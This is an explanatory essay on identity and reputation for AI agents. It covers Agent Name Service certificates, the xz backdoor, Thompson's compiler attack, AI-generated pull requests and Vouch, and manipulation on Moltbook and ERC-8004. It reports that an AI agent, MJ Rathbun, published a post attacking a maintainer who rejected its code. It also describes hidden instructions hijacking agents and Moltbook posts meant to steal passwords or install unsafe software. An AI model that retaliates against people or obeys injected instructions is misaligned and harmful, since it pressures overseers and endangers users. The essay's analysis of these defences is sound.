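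They also worry that a supplier could pass a security audit and then quietly change its model. ANS requires a new version number and a new certificate whenever an agent's software changes. The log can prove which version Tom declared and when, but not that he is running it. Courtney and colleagues leave proving that to future work, such as special hardware that reports what code it is running. Maya can see whether Tom has declared a change since his agent earned its reputation, but she has to trust that he declared every change.

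ANS also lacks the browser makers' power to punish. Anyone may run a registration authority, and Courtney and colleagues hope that a body like the CA/Browser Forum will eventually govern these authorities. Until then, it is unclear who would expel a careless authority. One company may also run both a registration authority and the log that records its work, and the draft acknowledges that some of its protections fail if the two collude. It suggests storing copies of the log's root in an independent ledger.

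The backers include GoDaddy, which sells domain names, and Infoblox, which sells domain-name management. Both would benefit if every agent needed a domain, but using domains also makes technical sense because the domain system already works worldwide. The project is at an early stage, and Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes all the published specifications as drafts.

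### Who is acting, and how it will behave

A valid certificate does not show that its owner is honest. The security firm PhishLabs found in late 2020 that 84 per cent of phishing sites, which trick people into giving up passwords, used the same kind of encrypted connection as real banks. The certificates were correct because the criminals did control those domains.

The gap is wider for AI agents, whose behaviour can change while their identity stays the same. If an attacker hijacks Tom's agent with instructions hidden in a message, the agent still holds Tom's keys and passes every identity check. Courtney and colleagues accept this limit. Their registration authority establishes who an agent is, while outside auditors and separate scoring services are supposed to judge how well its operator runs it and how it has behaved. The scores would draw on records such as completed payments and disputes,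 so they would face the same problems of silence, retaliation and false praise as eBay's.

A reputation can still be attached to an identity, but domains are cheap enough to allow whitewashing, where a cheat escapes a bad reputation by taking a new identity, as happened with new accounts on eBay. If a new domain costs $10 and Tom's agent can steal $65 from each buyer, Tom can abandon the domain after each theft and still make $55 each time. An organisation's legal identity is harder to replace, so attaching the record to that would deter more cheating and give Maya someone to sue.

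### Identity plans in late 2026

Many companies haven't adopted even basic identification for their agents. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* reports a survey of more than 1,600 technical leaders. Of these, 46 per cent said their organisations still identified agents by API keys, which are shared passwords. Anyone who steals such a key can pose as the agent. In a separate test, about 80 per cent of websites let through visitors posing as well-known AI agents.

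The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed agents in several sessions at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. Participants had not settled what an agent's identifier should refer to. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes one session that examined the difference between a piece of software and a running copy of it. If Maya's agent creates a second agent to negotiate delivery, Tom's agent might need to know about the software, the copy, Maya or only what the copy is allowed to do.

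The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has set up a group on trust and identity for AI agents, with meetings scheduled for November 2026 and January 2027. According to Biometric Update's *Entrust launches AI agent trust program as ITU develops identity frameworks*, the group treats identity and trustworthiness as separate questions and plans tests that would continually check whether an agent is keeping to its approved role. The article also reports that Entrust has launched a programme to verify companies' AI agents. Browser makers had stopped accepting Entrust's web certificates two years earlier.

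Estonia wants to issue official identity codes to AI agents. An Estonian agent that acts for someone now has to use that person's entire digital identity. Under the plan described in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026), a person could instead limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document or spending up to a fixed amount. Ilves (2026) explains in *Built for Delegation* that the plan extends the country's existing system for delegating authority and doesn't make agents legal persons, although some headlines suggested that Estonia was giving machines legal rights. Bug.hr's *Estonija prva u svijetu uvodi digitalni ID za AI agente* notes that the prime minister gave no starting date and didn't say who would be liable for an agent's mistakes.

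China's plan is broader. According to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, which relies on the *South China Morning Post*, a new seven-part national standard for connecting agents includes a single identity framework for all AI agents. Such a framework could make it much harder for an expelled agent's operator to return under another name. It could also let whoever runs the framework see what everyone's agents do.

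### The privacy cost

Agents can reveal more about people than web browsing does, because they carry their users' aims and constraints. Flanagan describes someone asking an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs to know very little of this, but if every service sees the same permanent identifier, companies could combine their records and work out the rest.

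The logs also create a privacy risk. Certificate Transparency already reveals the names of some sites before their owners announce them. ANS would let anyone read an agent's full registration history, which matters little for an airline but more for a person whose agent has its own domain. Looking up an agent can also reveal whom someone is about to deal with, much as the old revocation checks did. Courtney and colleagues say that keeping these queries private is not the registration authority's job, although an agent can make some of them unnecessary by carrying a copy of its own log receipt.

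Flanagan mainly argues that a service often doesn't need to know who is behind an agent. A shop may need proof that the agent has permission to buy, and a court may later need a name. Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, described in the section on eBay, offer one way to separate these two needs, since members of a community can recognise a returning cheat without learning who it is. But for Maya to sue, some intermediary would have to record the real name and reveal it in a dispute. That would give people less privacy than Friedman and Resnick intended, and the intermediary would become a target for thieves and governments.

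### AI and the cryptography behind certificates

All these credentials depend on nobody being able to work out a private key from the public one. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics to resist quantum computers. Both companies nevertheless brought forward their own move to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

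Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* says the organisation wasn't told the details. Mozilla's engineers assume that well-funded governments may now be able to break at least one widely used system, which would endanger a few valuable targets first. The keys of certificate authorities are among the most valuable, because anyone who had one could forge certificates for any site.

In the same week, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop accepting authorities' keys that use P-256, a common signature method. Google did not say P-256 was broken, and the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi told Reuters, in CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*, that nothing so far indicated the browser makers believed it was. According to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas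 web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026), P-256 authority keys signed 27.5 per cent of the 629 million certificates issued in November, and Google's own authority was among the largest affected.

Short certificate lifetimes make the change much easier. El Destape's *El cambio de seguridad de Chrome que podría mostrar alertas* reports that over 99 per cent of the affected certificates will expire before the deadline, so most sites only need to get their next one from a different key.

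Public logs also limit what a thief can do with an authority's key. Browsers that require log receipts would reject a forged certificate without them, and a forgery that is logged can be discovered. But the original Certificate Transparency standard allows logs to sign their receipts with P-256 too. Someone who could break those keys as well could forge the receipts and keep the certificate out of the logs.

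Chrome's planned replacement closes this gap by putting the certificates themselves in a Merkle tree. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a design in which the authority signs only the root, and each site sends browsers a short proof that its certificate is in the tree. An authority therefore can't issue a certificate without publishing it. The root needs a post-quantum signature, but one signature can cover millions of certificates. Google plans to introduce the first public versions in early 2027.

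ANS would have to change too. The April 2026 draft requires support for alternative signature methods but makes P-256 the default. The CA/Browser Forum's lifetime limits don't cover the private certificates that identify each version of an agent, so certificates with outdated signatures could stay in use for years unless the private authorities set short limits of their own.

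## Open-source software: trust earned by contributing

Open-source software has code that anyone can read, change and share. While a web certificate shows who controls a site, open-source projects have often accepted work from strangers whose real names they never learned. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting open-source code, a stranger can propose a change by opening a pull request. A maintainer, who has the right to alter the official version, then reviews the change and decides whether to merge it.

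For a long time, a useful patch, or proposed change, was evidence of good faith. A stranger had to understand the code, find something worth fixing and perhaps spend a weekend on it, which few people would do just to waste a maintainer's time. Mistakes were informative too. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a mentor who recalls that newcomers' patches used to reveal what had confused them.

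Contributors gained rights as their records grew. They usually started with small fixes that a maintainer checked, and a few eventually became maintainers themselves. Ghostty, for example, is a program for typing commands to a computer. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, writes that the first people promoted to maintainer had been active for months and had dozens of merged changes each. This system limits the harm a newcomer can do, but someone with a long record can do much more harm.

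### The xz back door

Many Linux systems use xz, a file compression program that Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan gained control of xz.

Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021 and followed it with useful ones. In spring 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained that Collin was too slow and should hand the project to someone else. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that Jia Tan might soon have a bigger role. Many of the email addresses used in the campaign appear nowhere else online, even in leaked data, and Cox thinks they were probably fake. If so, this was a small Sybil attack, in which one person used fake identities to make a whole community seem impatient.

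By the end of 2022, Jia Tan was a co-maintainer of xz, and co-maintainers could change the code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). In February 2024, Jia Tan hid malicious code in files that looked like test data, then published a release with a script that built this code into the program. On several popular versions of Linux, the software for remote logins loaded part of xz, so the attacker could run commands on those machines without logging in.

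Test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used Linux systems, had already adopted the release when the developer Andres Freund discovered the back door in late March. On the day Freund reported it privately, Jia Tan was asking Ubuntu, another Linux system, to adopt the release too.

### What a good record cannot prove

Jia Tan's patches were good evidence of skill but not of what Jia Tan would do with more power, because a patient attacker and an honest volunteer would send the same patches. In 1751 the philosopher David Hume described a "sensible knave" who deals honestly as a general rule and cheats only when he stands to gain, so his record looks just like an honest person's until he first cheats.

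A long trial period can even raise the share of patient attackers among those who pass it. Suppose that, of 1,000 newcomers, 499 are honest and will do good work for two years, 500 will give up or do poor work, and one is a patient attacker. After two years, 500 people remain, including the attacker. The group is more skilled, but the chance that a given member is an attacker has doubled from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. Honest volunteers also leave when they change jobs or have children, while an attacker with a paying sponsor can afford to stay.

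The prospect of exclusion didn't deter Jia Tan either. Whoever was behind the name stood to gain access to a vast number of computers and lost an identity that was useful mainly for the attack, whereas a medieval merchant who cheated could lose years of profitable trade under the only name he had.

### The University of Minnesota's flawed patches

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux's reviewers would notice deliberately harmful contributions. They sent developers of the kernel, the core of Linux, patches designed to introduce security flaws. The official report, quoted by the kernel developer Pavel Machek (2021), records that the researchers used false identities. None of this code reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

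The maintainers reacted most strongly in April 2021, when another developer at the university sent a faulty patch based on the output of an experimental code-checking tool. They suspected that the experiment was still going on, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, banned the whole university. The suspicion was wrong, according to an LWN article quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

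The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then organised a review of 435 past contributions connected with the university. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that reviewers found 349 to be correct and 39 to be faulty and still in need of reverting. Later changes had already fixed another 25, and the remaining 22 needed no correction. Kroah-Hartman eventually reverted 37 patches and thanked over 80 developers for their help, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. Most of the faults were probably ordinary mistakes, but the reviewers had to check everything because a planted flaw can look like an honest mistake.

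The board also told the university that it could regain trust by vetting research projects more thoroughly and having an experienced developer review its patches before submission. The university apologised again in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). The ban had punished people who had done nothing wrong, but it also gave the university a reason to supervise its own researchers. Kernel developers could negotiate with an institution that wanted to keep contributing, but not with the false identities.

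A reader commented below LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) that a real attacker, who wouldn't publish a paper afterwards, would probably never be spotted. Three years later, Freund spotted the xz back door, but only after Jia Tan had released it.

### A compiler that hides its own back door

Projects might try to rely less on authors by checking their code more carefully. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, explained a limit to this in the 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the instructions that a computer runs. Thompson's attack has three steps:

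1. Alter the compiler so that it adds a back door whenever it translates the program that checks people's passwords.
2. Alter it again so that it recognises its own source code and adds both alterations whenever it translates a new copy of itself.
3. Translate this altered compiler once, then delete the alterations from its source code.

Anyone who reads the source code of either program will now find nothing wrong, but the compiler's binary still adds the back door every time. Thompson built such a compiler and let colleagues copy it. They never found the back door, although they noticed the compiler grew each time it translated itself. Thompson suggested it might be more important to trust the people who wrote the software.

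In 2009 David A. Wheeler described a way to detect this attack with a second compiler from an independent source. The method works as follows:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The resulting binary will differ from the suspect one, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave as the source code describes.
2. Use this new binary to translate the same source code again.
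3. Compare the result with the suspect binary, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and was made by translating its own source code, the two binaries should be identical, as long as the same translation always gives the same result. If it contains Thompson's alterations, the new binary will lack them and the two will differ. The second compiler could contain other back doors without invalidating the test, as long as none affects this translation. The attacker also can't easily prepare for the test, because the defender can choose the second compiler after the attack.

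### Where reliance on authors remains

Wheeler's test shows that a compiler does what its source code describes, but someone still has to read that code and judge whether it is safe. The same is true of reproducible builds, which let anyone compile a program's source code and check that the result is identical to the published program. These methods can now cover very large systems. In 2023, Nieuwenhuizen and Courtès reported that GNU Guix, a system for building software, could trace a network of more than 22,000 build steps and packages back to a 357-byte program.

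Such checks might have exposed part of the xz attack. The script that activated the back door was in the release archive but not in the public source code, so comparing the two could have revealed it. Cox points out that projects routinely add scripts like this to their releases, so its presence alone wasn't suspicious. After the discovery, Arch Linux began building xz directly from the public source code.

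But anyone who rebuilt the program from the release archive would have reproduced the back door. The malicious code was also in the public source, disguised as test data. A reviewer would have had to ask what those files were for, and Jia Tan was the person best placed to answer.

### When effort stopped being evidence

AI has made it easy to produce plausible contributions, but checking them still takes a lot of work. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) quotes a complaint from Metasploit, a security-testing project, about submissions that "looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did". Someone who wants to add to their CV can now send dozens of such submissions in an afternoon.

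The burden on maintainers is clearest at curl, a program for transferring data that used to pay people who found security flaws. Afroz and colleagues report that the share of valid submissions fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. If each report takes an hour to check, finding one real flaw now takes 20 to 30 hours instead of about six. The project stopped paying for reports in January 2026.

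To look for a wider effect, Afroz and colleagues used activity from 2023 and 2024 to predict 2025 activity in 294 popular projects if earlier trends had continued. The projects received 6.8 per cent more pull requests than predicted, or about 520 extra per week. Maintainers merged roughly 41 per cent of pull requests from people who contributed to a project only once, 18 per cent below the predicted rate of about 50 per cent. The researchers couldn't see who had used AI, and other changes in 2025 may have contributed, but the result is what we would expect if a stranger's pull request had become weaker evidence of useful work.

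Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, counted submissions that maintainers had labelled "slop", meaning low-value AI output. They found 1,786 in 76 of the 10,000 popular projects they searched, and maintainers merged fewer than 1 per cent of them. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026. Two projects received 42 per cent of the total, and many others may use different labels or none, so these figures don't measure how common the problem is.

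Only 14 per cent of the contributors had disclosed at the start that they used AI. Maintainers sometimes had little evidence of AI use. In 117 cases they said that a submission looked like AI, and in 439 they gave no reason. Some of the rejected contributors may have been inexperienced people who wrote their own code.

Yang and colleagues studied the AI rules of 67 projects and software communities and found that many now filter contributions before reviewing them. Some require test results or prior approval of the idea. Jaeger, a tool for monitoring software, limits how many pull requests a newcomer can have open at once. Most of the 67 accept AI-assisted work under conditions such as disclosing the use of AI and having a person take responsibility for the work, while 14 mainly try to keep it out.

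### An AI agent's dispute with a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. It was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and complained that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

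In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions. He had spent longer describing and measuring one problem than he would have needed to fix it, because he wanted a new programmer to learn from it. Matplotlib's maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth having. For Shambaugh, much of the value of a newcomer's first contribution was in gaining a future colleague, and an agent that might soon disappear couldn't become one.

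The post persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Buyers on eBay withheld complaints because sellers might retaliate, and maintainers could likewise hesitate to reject contributions from an agent that can easily publish attacks on them.

It was unclear whether the agent had acted on its own or a person had told it to write the post. Shambaugh argues that the danger is similar either way, because one person could run a hundred such agents without being traceable. The difference still matters for deciding who is to blame. The operator eventually came forward, but Shambaugh had nobody to hold responsible when he wrote this account.

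### How Vouch works

Hashimoto released Vouch that same month to replace the lost evidence of effort with a personal recommendation. In the announcement, Hashimoto, posting as mitchellh, argued that AI had removed the "natural barrier to entry" that allowed projects to trust strangers by default. A project can use Vouch like this:

1. A newcomer introduces themselves on the project's page and explains how they would like to help.
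2. A maintainer vouches for them in a comment, and the software adds their name to a public list.
3. When someone opens a pull request, the software checks the list and can automatically close the request if their name is missing.
4. If a contributor abuses the privilege, a maintainer can denounce them, which blocks them from contributing.

It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains that people on Vouch's list can't vouch for others. This keeps control with the maintainers, unlike in PGP's web of trust. In a later release, Hashimoto let projects name other people who may vouch and let an organisation use one list for all its projects.

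A person who has been denounced gains little from opening a new account, because the new account hasn't been vouched for. But they can introduce themselves again, and an AI agent can write a convincing introduction in seconds. A vouch only gets someone's code reviewed, and a maintainer still has to approve it. Vouch can save maintainers time, but it wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan, whose early patches would have earned a vouch from almost anyone.

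### Adoption and effects

Vouch received 3,024 stars on GitHub within 11 days, and its code was copied 45 times, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use. Hashimoto adopted Vouch for Ghostty, and members of the Plone web-publishing project discussed it in *Vouch GitHub Action to handle AI slop and low-quality comments and PRs*.

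There is much less evidence about its effects. Yang and colleagues discuss Vouch but do not test whether any project's rules work. In a survey of 229 open-source contributors and maintainers by Afroz and colleagues, 39 per cent said they were likely to adopt checks based on identity or endorsement, compared with 73 per cent for stricter automatic tests.

Their pull request data also suggest a limit to what Vouch can do. About 95 per cent of the extra pull requests in 2025 came from people who contributed to the same project more than once. Some of these people were probably strangers sending several poor changes, and Vouch could stop them. Others may have been established contributors using AI to work faster, who would already be on the list.

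### Newcomers and shared lists

GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) warns that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors who act in good faith. The damage may take years to appear. Suppose a project attracts 100 newcomers a year and one in 50 eventually becomes a maintainer. If a new rule deters half the newcomers, the project loses one future maintainer each year, but at first its current maintainers will notice only that they have less to review. Afroz and colleagues call this a "rigidity trap".

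Hashimoto answers that an introduction should be enough. Writing one is a small burden for most people, but an even smaller one for an AI agent. Afroz and colleagues suggest asking newcomers to explain why a change is needed and what alternatives they considered, though they acknowledge that agents may learn to pass such tests too.

Hashimoto also hopes that projects with similar values will share their lists, so that a newcomer trusted by one doesn't have to start again at the next. This would help honest contributors, but it would also spread mistakes. Suppose maintainers wrongly vouch for one bad contributor in ten. If five projects judge a bad contributor independently, all five will vouch for that person only once in 100,000 cases. If four of them copy the first, all five will do so once in ten, and their agreement will look just as convincing. A mistaken denouncement would spread too,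 and the person would have to appeal to every project that had copied it.

*Show HN* describes a program by the developer rosslazer that combines the lists from across GitHub and gives each person a score, with more weight for vouches from projects that have more stars. The next step is to let projects use these scores to approve contributors automatically. Anyone with a GitHub account can star a project, so an attacker with many accounts could add stars to their own project and then use it to vouch for accomplices.

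Trust had begun to spread from xz to other projects even without such a tool. On 20 March 2024, eight days before Freund reported the back door, Collin asked the Linux kernel developers to list Jia Tan as a maintainer of the kernel's xz code. Cox sees no sign that Collin meant harm.

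## Moltbook and ERC-8004: two networks any AI agent could join

Some open-source maintainers now ask for an introduction before they review a stranger's code. By contrast, two networks that opened in January 2026 let in almost any AI agent. Moltbook, which launched on 28 January, is a forum where agents post, comment and vote. ERC-8004, which went live the next day, is a standard for public registries in which agents can list themselves and receive ratings.

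### Who was on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its owner's computer. As Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function*, an agent could register by sending the site a single request. Its owner was then supposed to confirm the account by email and with a post on X.

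Within days, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and calling for the end of humanity. Researchers at the security firm Wiz then discovered that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that, according to the records, about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, an average of 88 each. Agents that agreed with one another might therefore all have belonged to one person.

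The database also contained the agents' access keys, so anyone could have posted as any agent. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, Moltbook went offline, fixed the fault and reset every key.

### Telling scheduled posts from prompted ones

Li tried to identify which agents were acting without a person prompting them. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, in a cycle called its heartbeat, and the agent then reads the site and decides whether to post. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, while a person can tell it to post at any time.

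Li measured how regularly each agent posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 5 and 4 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.3. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1.0 as human-influenced.

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent counted as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Another 46,094 agents had posted too little to classify.

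The shutdown was a test of these categories. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. People who were actively prompting their agents would probably notice first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing. Li compares this with 36.9 per cent overall, and it is also higher than the 54.8 per cent in the main results.

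Another of Li's results is harder to reconcile with this. The share of autonomous agents rose from 9.2 per cent just before the shutdown to 47.9 per cent in the three days after it. Li's explanation, that scheduled agents didn't need anyone to reconnect them, contradicts the reasoning behind the test. Li also had no sample of agents known to be acting alone, and the timing categories matched neither what the agents wrote nor what kind of owners they had.

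The method may also miss many agents that nobody prompted. An agent that checks the site regularly and posts after a random one in eight of its checks would have a coefficient of √(1 − 1/8), or about 0.94, so Li's method would leave it unclassified. It would have to post after more than three-quarters of its checks to score below 0.5. One long interruption can raise the coefficient even further. Twenty gaps of four hours and one of 48 hours give about 1.5, which would count as human-influenced.

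The percentages are therefore rough. Even an agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals follows instructions that a person wrote, so timing can't show who chose its opinions. Still, none of the six viral topics Li traced began with an agent classed as autonomous. Posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43 per cent of the total before the shutdown to 0.06 per cent after it.

### Why a tie on Moltbook says little about trust

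Most interaction between agents on Moltbook went only one way. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied 27,269 agents over nine days and found that only 4.1 per cent of the pairs that interacted did so in both directions. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days and found a rate of 3.3 per cent, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. Li found a rate of about 1 per cent. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found about the same in *Let There Be Claws*, though they counted only comments made directly on posts.

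Conversations were also shallow. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 88.8 per cent of comments replied directly to a post and only 0.09 per cent were two or more levels further down. Researchers couldn't get every nested reply through Moltbook's interface, so the real threads may have been somewhat deeper. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. On Reddit, authors take part in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of their own threads.

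A Maghribi merchant who had a tie to an agent abroad had entrusted goods to that agent and learned what happened to them. A comment on Moltbook puts nothing at risk, so it can't show whether either party is reliable. Price and colleagues found that the median account was active for less than two and a half minutes, so most members also had little to lose from exclusion, which is like having a δ close to zero in the merchants' formula.

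Two connected agents could also have the same owner. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as matching names or duplicate posts, among 13.7 per cent of agents. In one case, 136 agents posted the same text 2,411 times to create cryptocurrency tokens.

Votes were no better as a guide. Of the 6.7 million comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, 97.3 per cent had no upvotes and only 1,084 had a downvote. eBay buyers also seldom left negative ratings, but each of their ratings at least followed a sale.

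### How much manipulation there was, and whether it worked

Estimates of harmful content depend on what researchers count. Zhang and colleagues searched for particular kinds of attack, such as hidden instructions, and found them in about 4 per cent of posts and comments. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) puts harmful content at 18.28 per cent of posts, most of which it classed as manipulative, a category it warns may be too broad. Another 1.48 per cent of posts were malicious, for example because they tried to steal passwords or persuade agents to install unsafe software. An agent that read 50 posts at random would have had a 53 per cent chance of seeing at least one malicious post.

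Most agents didn't do what the attackers asked, at least in their replies. Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9 per cent of responses as compliant and 7.5 per cent as defensive, meaning the agent warned others or reported the attack. In 17 per cent, the agent discussed the attack as an interesting philosophical idea. These figures cover only what agents wrote, not how many went on to leak a password or run a harmful program.

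Attack posts also received six times the average score of other posts, and the four highest-scoring posts on the site all tried to manipulate agents. These high scores may show how easy it was to fake votes rather than how persuasive agents found the posts. Three of the four posts came from accounts that Li had linked to a bot farm. Together with a fourth account, they wrote about a third of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all in one day and often within seconds of each other. Another member published code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once.

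Moltbook itself had much more power over its members. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, agents fetched a list of instructions from the site every 30 minutes and followed it. The researchers used archived copies of the list to study how changes to it affected the agents. Posting limits changed behaviour immediately, but advice such as "upvote good posts" had no effect until it became a step on the list. Anyone who joined therefore relied on the site's operators not to add harmful instructions.

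### After Meta bought it

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes Meta executive Vishal Shah praising it as a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". That would give people someone to hold responsible, but Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) reports that in October only 7.3 per cent of the 2.92 million agents listed on the site had a verified owner. Verification itself requires only an email address and an X account, and one person can have several of each.

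Activity had also become much more concentrated. Ten accounts wrote 52 per cent of the posts that Exame sampled from June to September, up from 6 per cent in the early weeks. One of these accounts averaged 410 posts a day, although the public limit of one every 30 minutes allows only 48. Exame couldn't tell whether the account had an exemption or the site had stopped enforcing the rule.

Agents now wrote less about consciousness and more about engineering and security, including why permissions should expire. Exame does not attribute these changes to Meta, because the biggest shift came three months after the purchase.

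### The case for "trustless" agents

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record kept by many independent computers so that no single operator can alter or delete past entries. It also runs smart contracts, which are programs that anyone can use and whose results are added to the record. ERC-8004 defines a set of these contracts to help agents assess strangers.

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) wrote *ERC-8004* because existing software lets agents exchange messages and tasks but assumes they already trust each other. They want every agent to have an identifier that works anywhere and that no company can take away. Anyone could then calculate a score from the permanent record of an agent's work, and scoring services could compete. They also want protection to increase with the value at risk. Ratings might be enough for ordering a pizza, while a medical diagnosis would need stronger evidence.

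"Trustless" here means that users don't have to rely on one company to run the system honestly. The earlier cases show why this is attractive. eBay didn't tell buyers how many of a seller's sales had gone unrated, and a certificate authority that Chrome drops has no independent body to appeal to. On a public blockchain, anyone can recalculate a score or look for fraud. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, but point out that a blockchain can't determine whether the information in it is true.

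If Tom listed his selling agent, the three registries would work like this:

- The identity registry gives the agent a number and links it to a file that describes what it does and how to reach it. The number is a token, so Tom can sell it.
- The reputation registry lets Maya's agent record a rating, with tags to explain what it measures and a link to any evidence. She can withdraw the rating later, but it stays visible.
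- The validation registry stores the results of independent checks. For example, another agent could repeat the work and lose a deposit if it reported a false result, or special hardware could prove which program had run.

Ratings are attached to the agent's number, so someone who bought the number from Tom would get his good record too. In De Rossi and colleagues' draft, an agent gave each customer permission to leave feedback when it accepted a job. In the version that went live, anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators can rate it, even if they have never dealt with it. The draft's rule would have tied ratings to jobs, but it would also have let Tom refuse permission to difficult customers and grant it to fake ones.

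### What people registered

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) made the first large measurement, collecting every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. BNB Smart Chain and Base run the same contracts as Ethereum at lower cost.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
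| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Typical cost of pushing a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file listing an address for contacting them. In their summary, Xiong and colleagues call these addresses live, but their figures are for addresses that agents declared, so fewer may have worked. More than half of the agents on Ethereum had no file.

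Not all of the empty entries were suspicious. People may reserve an identity before their agent is ready, and some platforms register agents in bulk for their customers. An account linked to one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them on to different owners. But the number of registrations is a very poor measure of how many agents are available to do business.

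### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

The ratings met none of the four conditions that Xiong and colleagues argue a score must meet before people can rely on it. The ratings must measure the same thing, each must reflect a real interaction, a few hostile ones must not be able to control the score, and faking the score must cost more than the fake could earn.

ERC-8004 lets reviewers enter almost any number and choose their own tags. Some used a scale of 0 to 5, some used 0 to 100, and others entered 1 for yes. On Base, 730 entries recorded revenue. If one reviewer gives an agent 90 out of 100 and another records $1,600 in revenue, the two entries average to a meaningless 845. Comparing only entries with the same tag doesn't fully solve the problem, because reviewers used different scales even within the tag "review".

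The contract's summary function takes a plain average, so one extreme entry can determine the result. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a reviewer can move the average to any target τ by entering

v = (n+1)τ − nm.

Suppose Tom's agent has nine ratings averaging 80. A rival could bring the average down to zero by entering a single rating of −720. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero too.

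Limiting entries to between 0 and 100 would stop this particular attack, but someone could still submit several false ratings of 100. The number needed to reach τ is

k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ), rounded up.

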